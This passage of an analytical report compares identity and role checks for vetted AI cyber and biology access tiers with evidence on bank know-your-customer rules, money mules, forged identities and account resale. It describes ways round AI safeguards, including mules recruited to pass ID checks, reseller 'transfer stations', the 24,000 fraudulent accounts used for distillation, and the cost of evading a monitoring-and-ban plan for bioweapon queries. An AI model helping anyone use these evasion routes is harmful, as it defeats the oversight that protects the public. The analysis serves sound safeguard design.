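Much of the rest is contractual. The organisation attests that it has controls such as channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and false information on the form is a material breach of contract. It also agrees to cover certain third-party claims if someone breaks the terms. A newly founded firm might have much less to lose by lying than an established university or drug company.

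Eligibility has changed most clearly for GPT-Rosalind. In April, OpenAI opened it only to qualified Enterprise customers in the United States (*Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research*, 2026). On 11 September, OpenAI extended it to eligible organisations worldwide. The company assesses whether the research has a clear public benefit and whether the organisation has proper oversight and can restrict the model to approved users in a secure setting.

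OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers. The Discovery tier supports everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments, with stricter monitoring. The Research tier gives access to the more advanced models and requires further review. A verified member of the organisation applies. After OpenAI's review, a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms and authorise activation. The organisation can't open the model to outside users.

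At universities in the United States, the head of a laboratory can also apply for a special academic plan. A laboratory elsewhere needs its institution to have an Enterprise or Business agreement with OpenAI, so American academics still have an advantage even though the programme has opened worldwide.

Anthropic also has a biology programme, though it has published less about how to join. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes an invitation-only Life Sciences Verification Program that relaxes biology safeguards for vetted researchers. Anthropic keeps its biology safeguards in place at every cyber tier.

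### The tiers compared

The table covers the programmes with published application routes.

| Tier | What it unlocks | Identity evidence | Role evidence | Who is eligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Defensive security work | Photo ID and possibly a selfie; business details for organisations | Description of security work | Individuals and organisations on paid plans |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Authorised attacks and exploit development | Applicant's ID and business details | Accreditation, CVE credit, certificates or records of past work, depending on the applicant | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans; up to 75 users |
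| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure | Applicant's ID and business details | Authority to test such systems, and tasks that Red Team Access blocks | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans; up to 25 users |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Fewer refusals on some general models | Government ID for individuals; separate process for organisations | Planned defensive work | Adults with a paid plan and hardware key; organisations |
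| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Fewer refusals on more models, plus specialist cyber models | "Stronger verification", details unpublished | Security capabilities and planned work; no published standard | Organisations, with some individual exceptions |
| OpenAI: Trusted Access for Biology | General models for biology research | Identity, affiliation and authority to apply | Research purpose that fits the institution | Organisations |
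| OpenAI: Rosalind Discovery | Specialised model for everyday research | Verification of the organisation | Research and intended use | Eligible organisations worldwide |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Research | More advanced specialised models | Verification of the organisation | Further review of research and intended use | Organisations approved for this tier |
| Google DeepMind: Fairwind | Gemini models for cyber defence | Background check on the organisation | Security history and ethical record | Google Cloud customers who meet its criteria |

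### A two-person firm applies

A hypothetical firm has two founders, both penetration testers, who registered it fourteen months ago. Its website describes its services, and a recent client will give a reference. It has no accreditation and no CVE credits. One founder holds the OSCP, a certificate in offensive security, and the other has ten years' experience but no certificate.

At Anthropic, either founder could apply for Defense Access as an individual, but Red Team Access would suit their work better. The firm could apply through a route for small companies that lack the usual credentials. A company using this route must have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its services, provide a client reference or a redacted document from the past year, and have at least two testers with offensive security certificates. The firm doesn't meet the last requirement, despite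 the second founder's experience, and a tester working alone never could.

The second founder could take the exam, or the firm could find a software flaw and get credit for it in the CVE catalogue. A recent credit in the firm's name would be enough by itself, and Anthropic has published no minimum severity for the flaw. Although the credit would be good evidence that the firm does security work, it would say little about what the firm intends to do next.

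If the second founder passes the exam, one founder submits the application with a passport, possibly a selfie, and the firm's registration details. That founder also declares that the firm has the required security controls, including background checks. In a firm this small, the founders vouch for each other. Anthropic could grant Defense Access while it considers the rest. If the firm is turned down, it can reapply after seven days.

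Red Team Access covers only work on a firm's own systems and independent bug hunting, so the founders couldn't yet start on a client's network. To work for clients, a firm must apply again and explain how its service runs and which officer takes responsibility. The target turnaround for this second application is about a week. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without the second approval.

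At OpenAI, each founder could buy a hardware key, pass the ID check and apply for Blue. Blue access would help them review code or confirm that a patch works. Judging by the 2.0 percent completion rate in August, it would do little for the exploit work that clients pay penetration testers to do. The firm could apply for Red as an organisation, but without published criteria the founders couldn't tell beforehand whether one certificate, two or a long client list would be enough.

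A small private testing firm would also have to work out whether client work counts as permitted use. OpenAI lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit permission, but it also says Daybreak is for internal use and directs outward-facing work to its partner programme, so a careful firm would ask before starting. Google is the least promising option because such a firm isn't among the groups it prioritised.

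### What the companies check and what they take on trust

The founders' passports and selfies verify identity. So does the registration number, in the limited sense that it shows the company exists.

Anthropic can verify an applicant's role by confirming the certificates, accreditations and CVE credits with the outside bodies that issued them. A redacted test report is weaker evidence, since the applicant wrote it and chose what to black out. The description of work required for Defense Access is weaker still, because anyone familiar with the profession could write a convincing one, though it can serve as a baseline for monitoring.

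Programmes rely almost entirely on the user's word that a particular job is authorised. Anthropic asks in-house and government red teams to confirm that someone with authority approves each test in advance, but they give this confirmation before most of the tests take place. The published evidence list for testing firms omits this confirmation, although the usage policy still applies to them. OpenAI likewise makes users responsible for staying within their permission. A verified tester who asks for help with a hospital network without the hospital's consent would therefore have passed every check required for access.

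Anthropic's Red Team tier therefore has the most specific published role check of the cyber programmes, though it mainly checks firms. OpenAI's Blue tier checks the person using the model more strongly but asks for less proof of that person's job. A developer could combine the two by requiring every member of an approved team to show an ID and use a hardware key. This would cost little for two founders but considerably more for a team of 75.

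The companies have published very little about how selective these checks are. Flynn reported more than 650 Fairwind partners in September, and the "thousands" of individuals OpenAI mentioned in April were a goal. None of the three companies appears to have released the number of applications it has received or rejected, or the number of approvals it has later revoked. OpenAI has disclosed one failure, a technical fault in its verification process. After correcting the fault, it removed access from some individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised but didn't say how many accounts were affected or explain what had gone wrong.

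## Whether financial identity checks reduce crime

The AI programmes are too new to have much of a record, but banks have been checking their customers for decades. Most researchers who have reviewed the results are unimpressed. Judge and Kashyap (2024), in *Anti-Money Laundering*, call the US system complicated and expensive, and write that it "seems far from effective". Nazzari and Reuter (2025), in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?*, found no evidence that laundering is declining, becoming harder or becoming more expensive.

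The harshest verdict comes from Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, who estimated that the rules affect less than 0.1 percent of criminal money.

### Where the 0.1 percent comes from

The calculation is a single division. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021) quotes the key passage, in which authorities intercept about $3 billion a year out of an estimated $3 trillion:

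$3 billion / $3 trillion = 0.001, or 0.1 percent

Elsewhere in the paper, Pol writes that criminals keep up to 99.95 percent of their proceeds, which would halve the rate. Pol calls the data "poorly validated" and warns that the findings cannot be definitive.

Both inputs resemble figures in *Estimating illicit financial flows resulting from drug trafficking* (2011), a report by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). UNODC pooled earlier studies and estimated that crime of all kinds brought in about $2.1 trillion in 2009, or 3.6 percent of world GDP, with a plausible range of 2.3 to 5.5 percent. It estimated that about $1.6 trillion of the total was available for laundering through the financial system. In 2018, 3.6 percent of world GDP would have been about $3.1 trillion, close to Pol's figure.

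UNODC urged caution about these totals because every method of estimating them has biases or gaps. The totals also depend heavily on which crimes are counted. Including tax and customs offences would raise them, while counting only transnational organised crime, such as drug trafficking, would cut the amount available for laundering to about $580 billion.

The figure for recovered money is no more reliable. UNODC relied on US government data, which showed $3.1 billion in money-laundering seizures across 38 of the 62 countries analysed, in 2010 or the latest year with data. North America accounted for more than 80 percent of the money.

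That $3.1 billion is about 0.1 percent of UNODC's highest estimate of all criminal proceeds, 0.2 percent of the $1.6 trillion it counts as available for laundering, and 0.5 percent of its total for organised crime. The last rate is too high because some of the seized money probably came from other crimes. If Pol's $3 billion also dates from around 2010, the calculation compares old seizures with a newer and larger estimate of crime, which makes the rate look too low.

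European figures suggest that UNODC missed many seizures. According to the Irish Examiner's *Europol report shows €2.4bn out of €110bn criminal assets frozen*, authorities in the European Union froze an average of €2.4 billion a year between 2010 and 2014, and eventually confiscated about half of it. At the exchange rates of the time, €2.4 billion was about $3.2 billion, more than UNODC had counted for the whole world. Europol, the EU's police agency, may have included more kinds of assets. But even the two totals combined come to only about $6.3 billion, or 0.4 percent of $1.6 trillion.

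Organised crime in the EU earns at least €139 billion a year, according to the latest EU figure. It comes from a working paper for a January 2026 meeting of justice ministers, as reported in Agence Europe's *Faced with a confiscation rate of less than 2%*.

| Area and period | Money recovered | Criminal money | Interdiction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, about 2010 | $3.1 billion seized | $1.6 trillion available for laundering | 0.2% |
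| World, Pol's estimate | About $3 billion | About $3 trillion | 0.1% |
| EU, 2010–14 | €2.4 billion frozen, €1.2 billion confiscated | €110 billion | 2.2% frozen, 1.1% confiscated |
| EU, 2026 working paper | No amount given | At least €139 billion | Below 2% confiscated |

The European rates are ten to twenty times Pol's, but much of the difference comes from the estimates of criminal money. The European estimate of €139 billion is less than 1 percent of the EU's economy, whereas UNODC put all criminal proceeds at 3.6 percent of the world economy. If that share applied to the EU, its criminals would earn about €650 billion a year, and the confiscation rate would fall below 0.5 percent.

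Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, dismisses such global totals as "facts by repetition" and sees no evidence that anyone uses them as a baseline for judging the rules. The totals are too rough to distinguish a recovery rate of 0.1 percent from one of 0.4 percent. Still, authorities would have to seize $80 billion a year to recover even 5 percent of UNODC's $1.6 trillion, about 25 times the seizures UNODC counted. Better data seem unlikely to reveal that much in uncounted seizures.

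### What a seizure rate can't measure

Pol treats the money that authorities recover as the rules' effect on criminal finances. In one respect this overstates their effect, because authorities would have recovered some of the money without the rules. For example, a court that convicts a drug dealer can often confiscate the profits even without a laundering conviction.

Ferwerda's *The Effectiveness of Anti-Money Laundering Policy* (2018) uses figures on confiscations for laundering from three EU countries, the only ones that supplied usable data. Most of the people convicted of laundering there had laundered the proceeds of their own crimes, so Ferwerda counted only a share of the money, in proportion to the convictions for laundering on someone else's behalf.

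In another respect, a seizure rate can greatly understate the burden that the rules place on criminals. Suppose a gang pays a professional 10 percent to launder $1 million that it could have banked for free without the rules. The rules cost the gang $100,000 in fees, while a 0.1 percent seizure rate costs it an average of $1,000. The seizure rate would capture only about 1 percent of the burden.

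Defenders of the rules need evidence that the rules make criminals pay more to launder money, and there is very little. The 2006 article *Money Laundering* concluded that, apart from anecdotes, nobody knew how the rules affected the price of laundering or people's willingness to commit crimes. Nearly two decades later, Nazzari and Reuter found no sign of rising costs.

UNODC noted that authorities seize more than 20 percent of the world's illicit opiates and more than 40 percent of its cocaine, and asked whether launderers could really be so much smarter than drug traffickers. Laundered money is harder to seize partly because investigators have to connect a bank balance to a crime, whereas cocaine is illegal almost anywhere police find it.

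Seizing 40 percent of the cocaine has not ended the trade. Andean farmers earned only about $1 billion of the roughly $85 billion in cocaine sales in 2009, so traffickers can replace lost shipments fairly cheaply. A criminal market can therefore survive a high seizure rate, and enforcement can deter crime even when little is seized.

The purpose of the rules is also unclear. When Ferwerda and other researchers asked officials and prosecutors across the EU what the policy was for, some said reducing laundering, and others said fighting drug crime, confiscating assets or stopping tax evasion. Some simply said that their country had to comply with FATF's recommendations, which a country could do without preventing any crime. Levi suspects that the vagueness is part of the policy's appeal, since people with different aims can all support it.

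Ferwerda tried to weigh the policy's costs and benefits for a hypothetical EU country of 10 million people. The measurable costs were about €44 million a year and the confiscated money was about €474,000, a ratio of 93 to 1, close to Pol's 100 to 1. But confiscated money was the only one of Ferwerda's six possible benefits with enough data for an estimate. The benefits without estimates included less laundering and fewer underlying crimes, which are the main reasons to have the policy, and Pol's comparison in effect values them at zero.

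### A test across countries

A more direct test is whether crime falls in countries that tighten their rules, compared with similar countries that don't. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) ran this test in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, using FATF's evaluation schedule.

FATF and its regional partners evaluate almost every country about once a decade. A bad result can put a country on a public list that deters foreign banks and investors, so governments have a strong incentive to fix their weaknesses. Average compliance scores, on a scale of 1 to 4, rose by 0.34 to 0.44 points in the three years after an evaluation. In the roughly seven years between evaluation periods, they rose by only 0.07.

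FATF sets the order of evaluations at the start of each round, based mainly on when each country was last evaluated, so a change in crime is unlikely to have prompted the evaluation. Fracassi and colleagues matched each evaluated country with five others of similar income, population and earlier compliance that were not under evaluation at the time. They compared how the two groups changed from two years before the evaluation to four years after.

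Fracassi and colleagues found that recorded money-laundering cases rose by 31 percent more in the evaluated countries. They give 37 percent in another version of the abstract, so the exact size is uncertain. They found no measurable change in corruption, bribery, fraud, human trafficking, the retail prices of heroin and cocaine, drug treatment or overdoses.

Fracassi and colleagues warn against reading this as proof that the rules don't reduce crime. Better detection could raise the number of crimes recorded while deterrence lowers the number committed, and the two effects could cancel out. Crime data are noisy, and four years may be too short for criminals to change their behaviour. Criminals may also move their money to a country with weaker rules, in which case a local drop in crime would do little to reduce crime worldwide.

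The number of fraud cases depends on how hard the police look, so better detection could hide a deterrent effect. This is less of a problem for overdose deaths and the street price of heroin, which mostly don't depend on detection. If tighter rules had seriously hurt drug dealers, these measures might have shown an effect. But dealers buy from an international market, and one country's banks may have little influence on it.

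The study also tests a fairly small change, since 0.4 points is less than half the gap between adjacent grades such as "partially compliant" and "largely compliant". The results suggest that modest improvements don't produce large drops in crime within four years, but they can't show what would happen if banks stopped checking customers altogether.

Even the rise in laundering cases is hard to interpret. According to Levi, the easiest way for a country to please FATF's evaluators is to prosecute more people for laundering the proceeds of their own crimes. A drug dealer who would have gone to prison anyway gets an extra charge, and the country gains a laundering case without catching anyone new. Some of the 31 percent may be cases like this.

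### High marks for compliance

FATF now assesses a country's rules separately from their results. Its evaluators grade a country's technical compliance with each of the forty recommendations, from non-compliant to compliant. Since 2014 they have also graded effectiveness on eleven "immediate outcomes", from low to high.

The Basel Institute on Governance's *Global Fight Against Money Laundering* (2025), which summarises the institute's annual index of laundering risk, reports that countries' technical compliance is gradually improving but effectiveness remains "alarmingly low".

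The effectiveness grades don't measure crime either. Levi explains that evaluators ask for evidence such as the number of suspicious activity reports, prosecutions and confiscations, but assume that preventive measures work without measuring their impact. Some countries also hire consultants who know what evaluators like to see, and a country that admits its weaknesses may get a worse grade than one that hides them. Malaysia's 2018 assessment of its own laundering risks left out the scandal at the state investment fund 1MDB, one of the largest alleged thefts of public money in history.

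High grades may partly reflect wealth. Fracassi and colleagues found that countries with twice the income per person scored about 0.16 to 0.27 points higher. They also cite a 2015 study by Chong and Lopez-de-Silanes that found less laundering in countries with stricter rules. But rich countries also tend to have better police and courts, so the rules may not be the reason.

Researchers disagree about why the results are so poor, and the lessons to draw from banking depend on the reason. Nazzari and Reuter blame much of the failure on weak implementation. The countries that pushed for the system left out critical parts of it, and major banks repeatedly failed to comply. The Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025), which summarises their review, gives the example of the United States, whose rules did not cover lawyers and real estate professionals. Regulators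 have fined virtually every large US and West European bank for violations. These fines seem to do little to discipline banks, since studies find that they either have no effect on share prices or raise them.

Pol regards blaming the banks as "a convenient fiction" and suspects the basic design is at fault. In that case, more careful checks might mostly produce more paperwork. But if Nazzari and Reuter are right, a company that took its checks seriously could do much better than the average bank.

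The cross-country study gives Pol some support, because countries that improved their compliance recorded more laundering cases but no clear fall in other crimes. However, it measures whole countries' efforts, and a country can pass better laws while many of its banks remain careless.

### Evidence for each purpose of a check

Nearly all of this research measures the whole anti-money-laundering regime. After an evaluation, a country may tighten identity checks, reporting duties and confiscation laws at the same time. Fracassi and colleagues average dozens of grades, only some of which concern checks on customers, so nobody can tell how much of the 31 percent comes from identity checks. The evidence also varies considerably across the four purposes a check can serve.

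Of the jobs that know-your-customer rules are meant to do, keeping criminals out comes closest to relying on the identity check alone. The most relevant evidence comes from cryptocurrency, where some rules require exchanges to screen customers only when a transaction exceeds a certain size. Nershi, a researcher at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, looked for customers who adjust their transactions to stay below that limit.

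The method, called bunching estimation, assumes that transaction sizes would be spread fairly smoothly if nobody cared about the limit. If about 1,000 transactions would normally fall just under the limit but the data contain 3,000, the extra 2,000 probably come from people avoiding the check.

Nershi found that customers choose transaction sizes that escape screening, and that exchanges' other monitoring doesn't make up for this. Some of these customers may only want privacy, so the result doesn't measure how many criminals got through. It does show that a check with an exemption misses many of the people who most want to avoid it.

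How diligent a bank is seems to matter too. Fracassi and colleagues cite 2020 work by Gao and colleagues suggesting that banks relax compliance when profits fall and then take on more criminal clients. If so, stricter banks must keep some criminals out, though anyone rejected by one bank can try another.

*Drug money and bank lending*, by Slutzky, Villamizar-Villegas and Williams, provides the best evidence that tighter rules can drive criminal money out of banks. They used earlier cocaine confiscations to measure how exposed each Colombian municipality was to the drug trade. After Colombia tightened its rules, bank deposits grew more slowly in the more exposed places. Where exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between municipalities, deposit growth was 1.2 percent lower, which put it 12.4 percent below its earlier average.

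The money presumably went elsewhere, perhaps into cash, property or another country. Criminals don't always need a bank. UNODC estimated that $53 billion of the $84 billion in cocaine profits was available for laundering, and that the share was 92 percent for wholesalers but 46 percent for street-level sellers. Small dealers can spend much of their income as cash, which identity checks at banks can't prevent.

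Tighter enforcement can also change which banks people use. In *The Weight of Compliance*, Agca, Slutzky and Zeume studied US counties and found that stricter enforcement raised costs most for small banks in counties more exposed to laundering. Small banks there shrank while large ones grew. Total lending in these counties did not fall relative to others, and house prices rose. The study measures effects on banks and local economies, so it does not show whether criminals also changed banks or stopped using them.

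Deterrence has the weakest evidence, partly because it is hard to observe. The decline in Colombian deposits is consistent with it. The decline became noticeable only 18 months after the rules changed, around the time prosecutors began to receive many more laundering cases. The rules apparently had little effect until people, or their banks, had reason to fear enforcement. But deposits can also fall because banks turn customers away, and people who avoid banks may still be in the drug trade.

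The cryptocurrency customers also responded to the prospect of an identity check, but they kept trading and easily made their transactions smaller. Neither study shows that anyone committed fewer crimes, and the cross-country comparison found no clear sign of a reduction in crime.

The evidence on detection is more favourable, at least for the early steps. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (2019) compared Italian banks' reporting before and after inspections. Banks filed more suspicious activity reports after they were inspected, especially when the authority followed up with some kind of action.

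A bank that fears fines may report anything slightly odd, which makes the useful reports harder to find, a problem economists call crying wolf. In Italy, however, the number of high-quality reports rose along with the total. This is good evidence that supervision can make banks share more useful information, though it measures the effect of inspecting banks rather than identifying customers.

It is less clear whether suspicious transaction reports lead to convictions. *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead* (2025) found that countries with more reports also had more laundering convictions, though each additional report was associated with a smaller increase. This relationship held when the study controlled for the size of the police force and the shadow economy, but disappeared when it also controlled for changes over time and fixed differences between countries. A government therefore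 can't expect more convictions just because its banks file more reports.

Reports can still be valuable if they help with cases police are already working on. Nazzari and Reuter consider this the system's real achievement, and they found evidence that it helps authorities enforce the law against criminal enterprises. According to the Global Anticorruption Blog's description of the US findings in their review, reports from banks, casinos and other institutions frequently support investigations of drug traffickers and human smugglers by adding details about a suspect's activities or corroborating other evidence.

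The support here is stronger than for the other three jobs, but it has limits. Levi notes that it is often hard to trace what happens to reports after filing, and that they frequently lead to no visible prosecutions or recovered money, especially in the countries that file the most. A report that only confirms what detectives already know is also less valuable than one that solves the case, and investigators might have obtained some of the same facts by asking the bank directly.

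Identity checks can help an investigation even if the bank never reported the customer's activity as suspicious. When detectives trace a payment to an account, the bank can give them the customer's name and address only if it recorded them.

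## Borrowed, bought and forged identities

A name on file helps investigators only if it belongs to the person who used the account. Criminals can keep their own names out of the records by borrowing a money mule's account, applying with a stolen or invented identity, or taking over an account whose owner has already passed the check.

A careful check of documents and faces should expose a stolen or invented identity. Even a perfect check would miss a mule, whose passport and face are genuine, and it wouldn't stop someone from taking over an account afterward.

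Cifas, a British fraud-prevention body, keeps a database of cases reported by its nearly 800 members, which include banks, shops, insurers and telecoms firms. For the first half of 2026, its *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports nearly 130,000 identity frauds, nearly 40,000 account takeovers and more than 13,000 cases linked to mules.

This doesn't mean that stolen identities are ten times as common as mules, because victims of identity theft have every reason to report it, unlike mules, who want to keep quiet. The totals also cover phone contracts and shopping accounts, not just banking, and they count reports, so one criminal can account for many of them.

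### People who lend their accounts

People under 30 make up 57 percent of the mule cases in the British data, and people under 21 make up 17 percent. According to Cifas' *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), recruiters find mules through fake job offers and "business opportunities", or by overpaying them for something they are selling online. Some mules do not know they are taking part in a crime.

Mule cases rose to 13,000 in early 2026, 69 percent more than in the first half of 2025, but much of the rise may come from better reporting. Cifas introduced a new category for mules and received more than 22,000 reports under it in 2025. If both sets of figures count mules in the same way, about 7,700 of those cases came in the first half of the year and about 14,300 in the second. The early 2026 total would then be slightly lower than the total for the previous six months.

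Police figures are just as hard to interpret. Europol and its partners run a yearly operation against mules, mostly in the autumn. Police identified 18,351 mules in 2021, according to the European Banking Federation (2021), and 8,755 the next year, according to the federation's *2 469 money mules arrested in worldwide crackdown against money laundering* (2022). For 2023, *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules* gives 10,759. The count probably depends on how hard police looked, and where, since the number of mules is unlikely to have halved in a year and then grown by a quarter.

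India has by far the largest count. By 30 June 2026, the authorities had shared 3.2 million suspected mule accounts with banks through a registry that opened in September 2024, as Free Press Journal's *Centre blocks 3718 fraudulent apps, saves 11158 crore from cyber fraud* (2026) reports. That is about 500,000 more than the March figure in News On AIR's *Govt Saves Over ₹8,600 Crore in Cyber Fraud Cases* (2026). The registry counts accounts rather than people, and it includes only "Layer 1" accounts, which receive a victim's money first, not those further down the chain. Detection is also improving, so the count could rise even if the number of mules didn't. The central bank's detection software was running in 26 banks by March, according to TaxGuru's *AI Tool Launched to Detect Mule Accounts Used in Cyber Fraud* (2026).

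All these figures count only detected mules, so they don't measure what share of bank customers lend their accounts. But they show that criminals can recruit very large numbers of account holders in countries where banks have checked identity documents for decades.

A few people who lend their identities can also supply many accounts. In July 2026, Spanish police broke up a group that had taken €140 million from its victims. The group used at least 800 bank accounts and 120 business accounts but only 67 outside mules, according to SC Media's *Spanish police dismantle €140 million investment fraud and BEC cybercrime ring* (2026). If the mules held all 800 bank accounts, they averaged about twelve each.

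An AI misuser would find it harder to get twelve accounts from one person, because only a handful of companies offer the most capable models, and each can limit a person to one account. But a misuser may need only one, since someone who wants help with a pathogen can ask all their questions from the same account. Launderers need many because banks notice large sums.

Lending an AI account may also seem less risky to the lender. Bank mules handle stolen money, and police arrest some of them, although arrests in 2021 and 2023 equalled only about a tenth of the mules identified. Someone who lends a chatbot login sees no stolen money and may think of it as sharing a subscription. Banks also often learn about mules from fraud victims, who report where they sent their money. When someone asks a model for dangerous information, there is no victim to complain unless an attack follows, and even then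 the attack may not be traced to the account.

### Stolen and invented identities

British firms reported more than 242,000 identity frauds in 2025, 3 percent fewer than the year before. Cifas attributed the fall to criminals moving towards account takeover, but identity fraud then rose 9 percent in the first half of 2026. About two-thirds of the 2026 cases targeted bank accounts and payment cards.

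Some criminals use a real person's details, while others build a synthetic identity, which combines real and invented details into a customer who doesn't exist. Synthetic identities are harder for investigators because no victim will notice an unfamiliar account and the name doesn't lead to a real person.

AI has made convincing fakes easier to produce. The European Banking Federation's account of the 2023 operation describes criminals using AI-made identities to get past the checks when opening accounts online, and Cifas reports growing concern about AI impersonation and altered documents, but neither gives a number. The most useful figure for access tiers would be the share of forgeries that pass a check with a photo ID and a live selfie. Counts of reported fraud don't reveal that share, because a rise could mean that more fakes get through or that banks catch more of them.

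According to the European Banking Federation, some organised mules travel abroad to open accounts, often with fake documents. A better document check would stop those with fake documents but not mules who use their own passports.

### Accounts that change hands later

British firms reported more than 78,000 account takeovers in 2025. About 90 percent involved mobile phone products, online shops and personal credit cards, so the total is a poor measure of how often criminals take over bank accounts.

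A SIM swap is a kind of takeover in which a criminal gets control of someone's phone number and receives the security codes meant for the owner. Cases rose by 402 percent in the first half of 2026, to 4,109, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High in 2026* (2026). The percentage is so high partly because there were only about 800 cases before, but SIM swaps now make up roughly one takeover in ten.

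The owner of a verified account can also sell it. To the company, a sale can look much like a takeover, since a new person starts using an account that someone else verified. But the seller cooperates, and can pass on anything the company sent or asked for at sign-up. Wu (2026), in *Claude puts up a wall as ID checks complicate access*, predicted that Anthropic's document checks might make older Claude accounts valuable for this reason.

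### What an identity costs

People trade accounts quite openly. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) found more than 38,000 listings for social media accounts on public marketplaces and fewer than 100 on underground forums.

The cheapest product is a passed phone check. Most online services confirm a new user by texting a code to a phone number, and some businesses sell these confirmations in bulk. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes an index of what the confirmations cost on more than 500 platforms. In the year to July 2025, the average price was $0.10 in the UK and $0.26 in the US, but $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the higher prices to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. ID rules can therefore make fake accounts more expensive,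 even if they don't end the trade.

Stolen identities cost more. *Know Your Cybercriminal* (2023) studied a market for stolen user profiles, which let a buyer impersonate the victim online. In about five months of 2021, the market sold roughly 20,000 profiles at an average of $27. These prices are five years old, and a profile that gets a buyer into a shopping account might not get them past a live selfie check.

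The best available comparison for the price of a real, cooperating person's identity comes from Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove that each user is a unique human. Qian (2026), in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, reports that a black market sold iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. More trusted accounts can cost much more. *SecuritySnack*, from the security company DomainTools, describes a shop that charged up to €300 for high-standing Google advertising accounts.

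At the US price for phone checks, 20,000 accounts would cost about $5,200. If each account needed a real person at $30, they would cost $600,000, and finding that many people would probably push the price up. A document check can therefore be a serious obstacle for someone who needs accounts in bulk, but it adds about $30 for someone who needs one account.

Redwood Research's plan for biology access uses a passport check to stop banned users from coming back, so it depends on this price. In its example of a bioweapon project, the monitors would catch the attacker about five times over 100 queries. At $30 per identity, the attacker could replace each banned account and finish the project using about six identities, for about $180.

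That estimate is far too simple because each ban would also give the FBI a real lender to question, and one of those lenders might lead to the recruiter. The plan can work even if identities are cheap, provided investigators work faster than the attacker, but the passport check alone wouldn't provide much protection. The $30 figure also comes from a different system. Nobody appears to have published a price for an account in one of the vetted cyber or biology tiers.

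### The 24,000 Claude accounts

The best-documented AI case predates Anthropic's document checks. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy abilities from Claude. Distillation means training a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. It is a normal technique, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from using Claude this way, and the company doesn't sell access in China.

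The accounts exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. According to Anthropic, the laboratories went through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

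Anthropic is accusing its competitors, and it used the case to argue for export controls on AI chips, so it had reasons to stress the scale. But it also gave specific evidence. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic used request metadata to trace accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers, and found metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

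Anthropic could therefore work out who was behind the accounts even though the names on them were useless. This is encouraging for developers that want to trace misuse, although a laboratory sending millions of requests leaves far more clues than one person sending a hundred. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which would be more than enough for Redwood Research's hypothetical bioweapon project.

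The case shows that an organised group can hold thousands of accounts at a company that relies mainly on phone numbers, payment cards and location, and that banning accounts one at a time doesn't drive the group away. It doesn't show that anyone got into a vetted tier. The laboratories wanted general skills such as coding and reasoning, which any paying customer could use, and many of their prompts looked harmless. They also needed enormous volume, unlike someone looking for a few dangerous answers.

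Anthropic said fraudsters most often exploited three routes, namely educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, and that it had strengthened verification for all three. Each route depends on a claim about what the applicant does, so its abuse bears on role checks. Anthropic didn't say how carefully it had checked those claims, but fraudsters evidently found some of them easy to make.

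### Resale after the document checks

In April 2026, Anthropic introduced its ID check for some Claude users, but the resale trade continued. Qian describes a market of "transfer stations", servers outside China that pass on requests from Chinese customers as if they were the servers' own. Customers include students, professors, hobbyists and software companies, and they typically pay 70 to 90 percent less than Anthropic charges.

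Qian also reports that agents recruit people in poorer African and Latin American countries to pass identity checks in person. These recruits play the same role as money mules in financial crime. Qian based this claim on informal conversations and desk research, so it is decent evidence that the practice exists but doesn't show how common it is.

*How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, a WIRED article written after the checks began, also found sellers offering Claude accounts on Telegram and the shopping site Taobao. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman replied that the company uses a range of changing detection systems, including identity verification, and works to disrupt reseller networks.

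Most of these accounts may never have faced a document check, so their resale doesn't prove that such checks have failed. Anthropic introduced the checks gradually and shows them only in certain situations, such as when a user tries to reach particular features. Qian could still use Claude from mainland China through a server in Singapore without being asked for ID. The trade shows that selective checks leave plenty of unchecked accounts to resell. A vetted tier that checks every applicant is harder to exploit, but the resale market offers little evidence of how much harder.

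Resellers create a different problem, because one verified customer can forward requests from thousands of strangers. Even if the customer's passport is genuine, the developer sees only the customer and can't tell which stranger asked a dangerous question. According to Qian, resellers can set up a replacement within hours of a ban.

Buying from a reseller is risky for a misuser too. The reseller can read and keep every request, and could blackmail the customer or sell the records. The customer may also get the wrong model, so someone planning an attack might hesitate to rely on its answers. Qian cites an audit of 17 resellers by researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, in which access sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37 percent on a medical test, while Google's own service scored about 84 percent.

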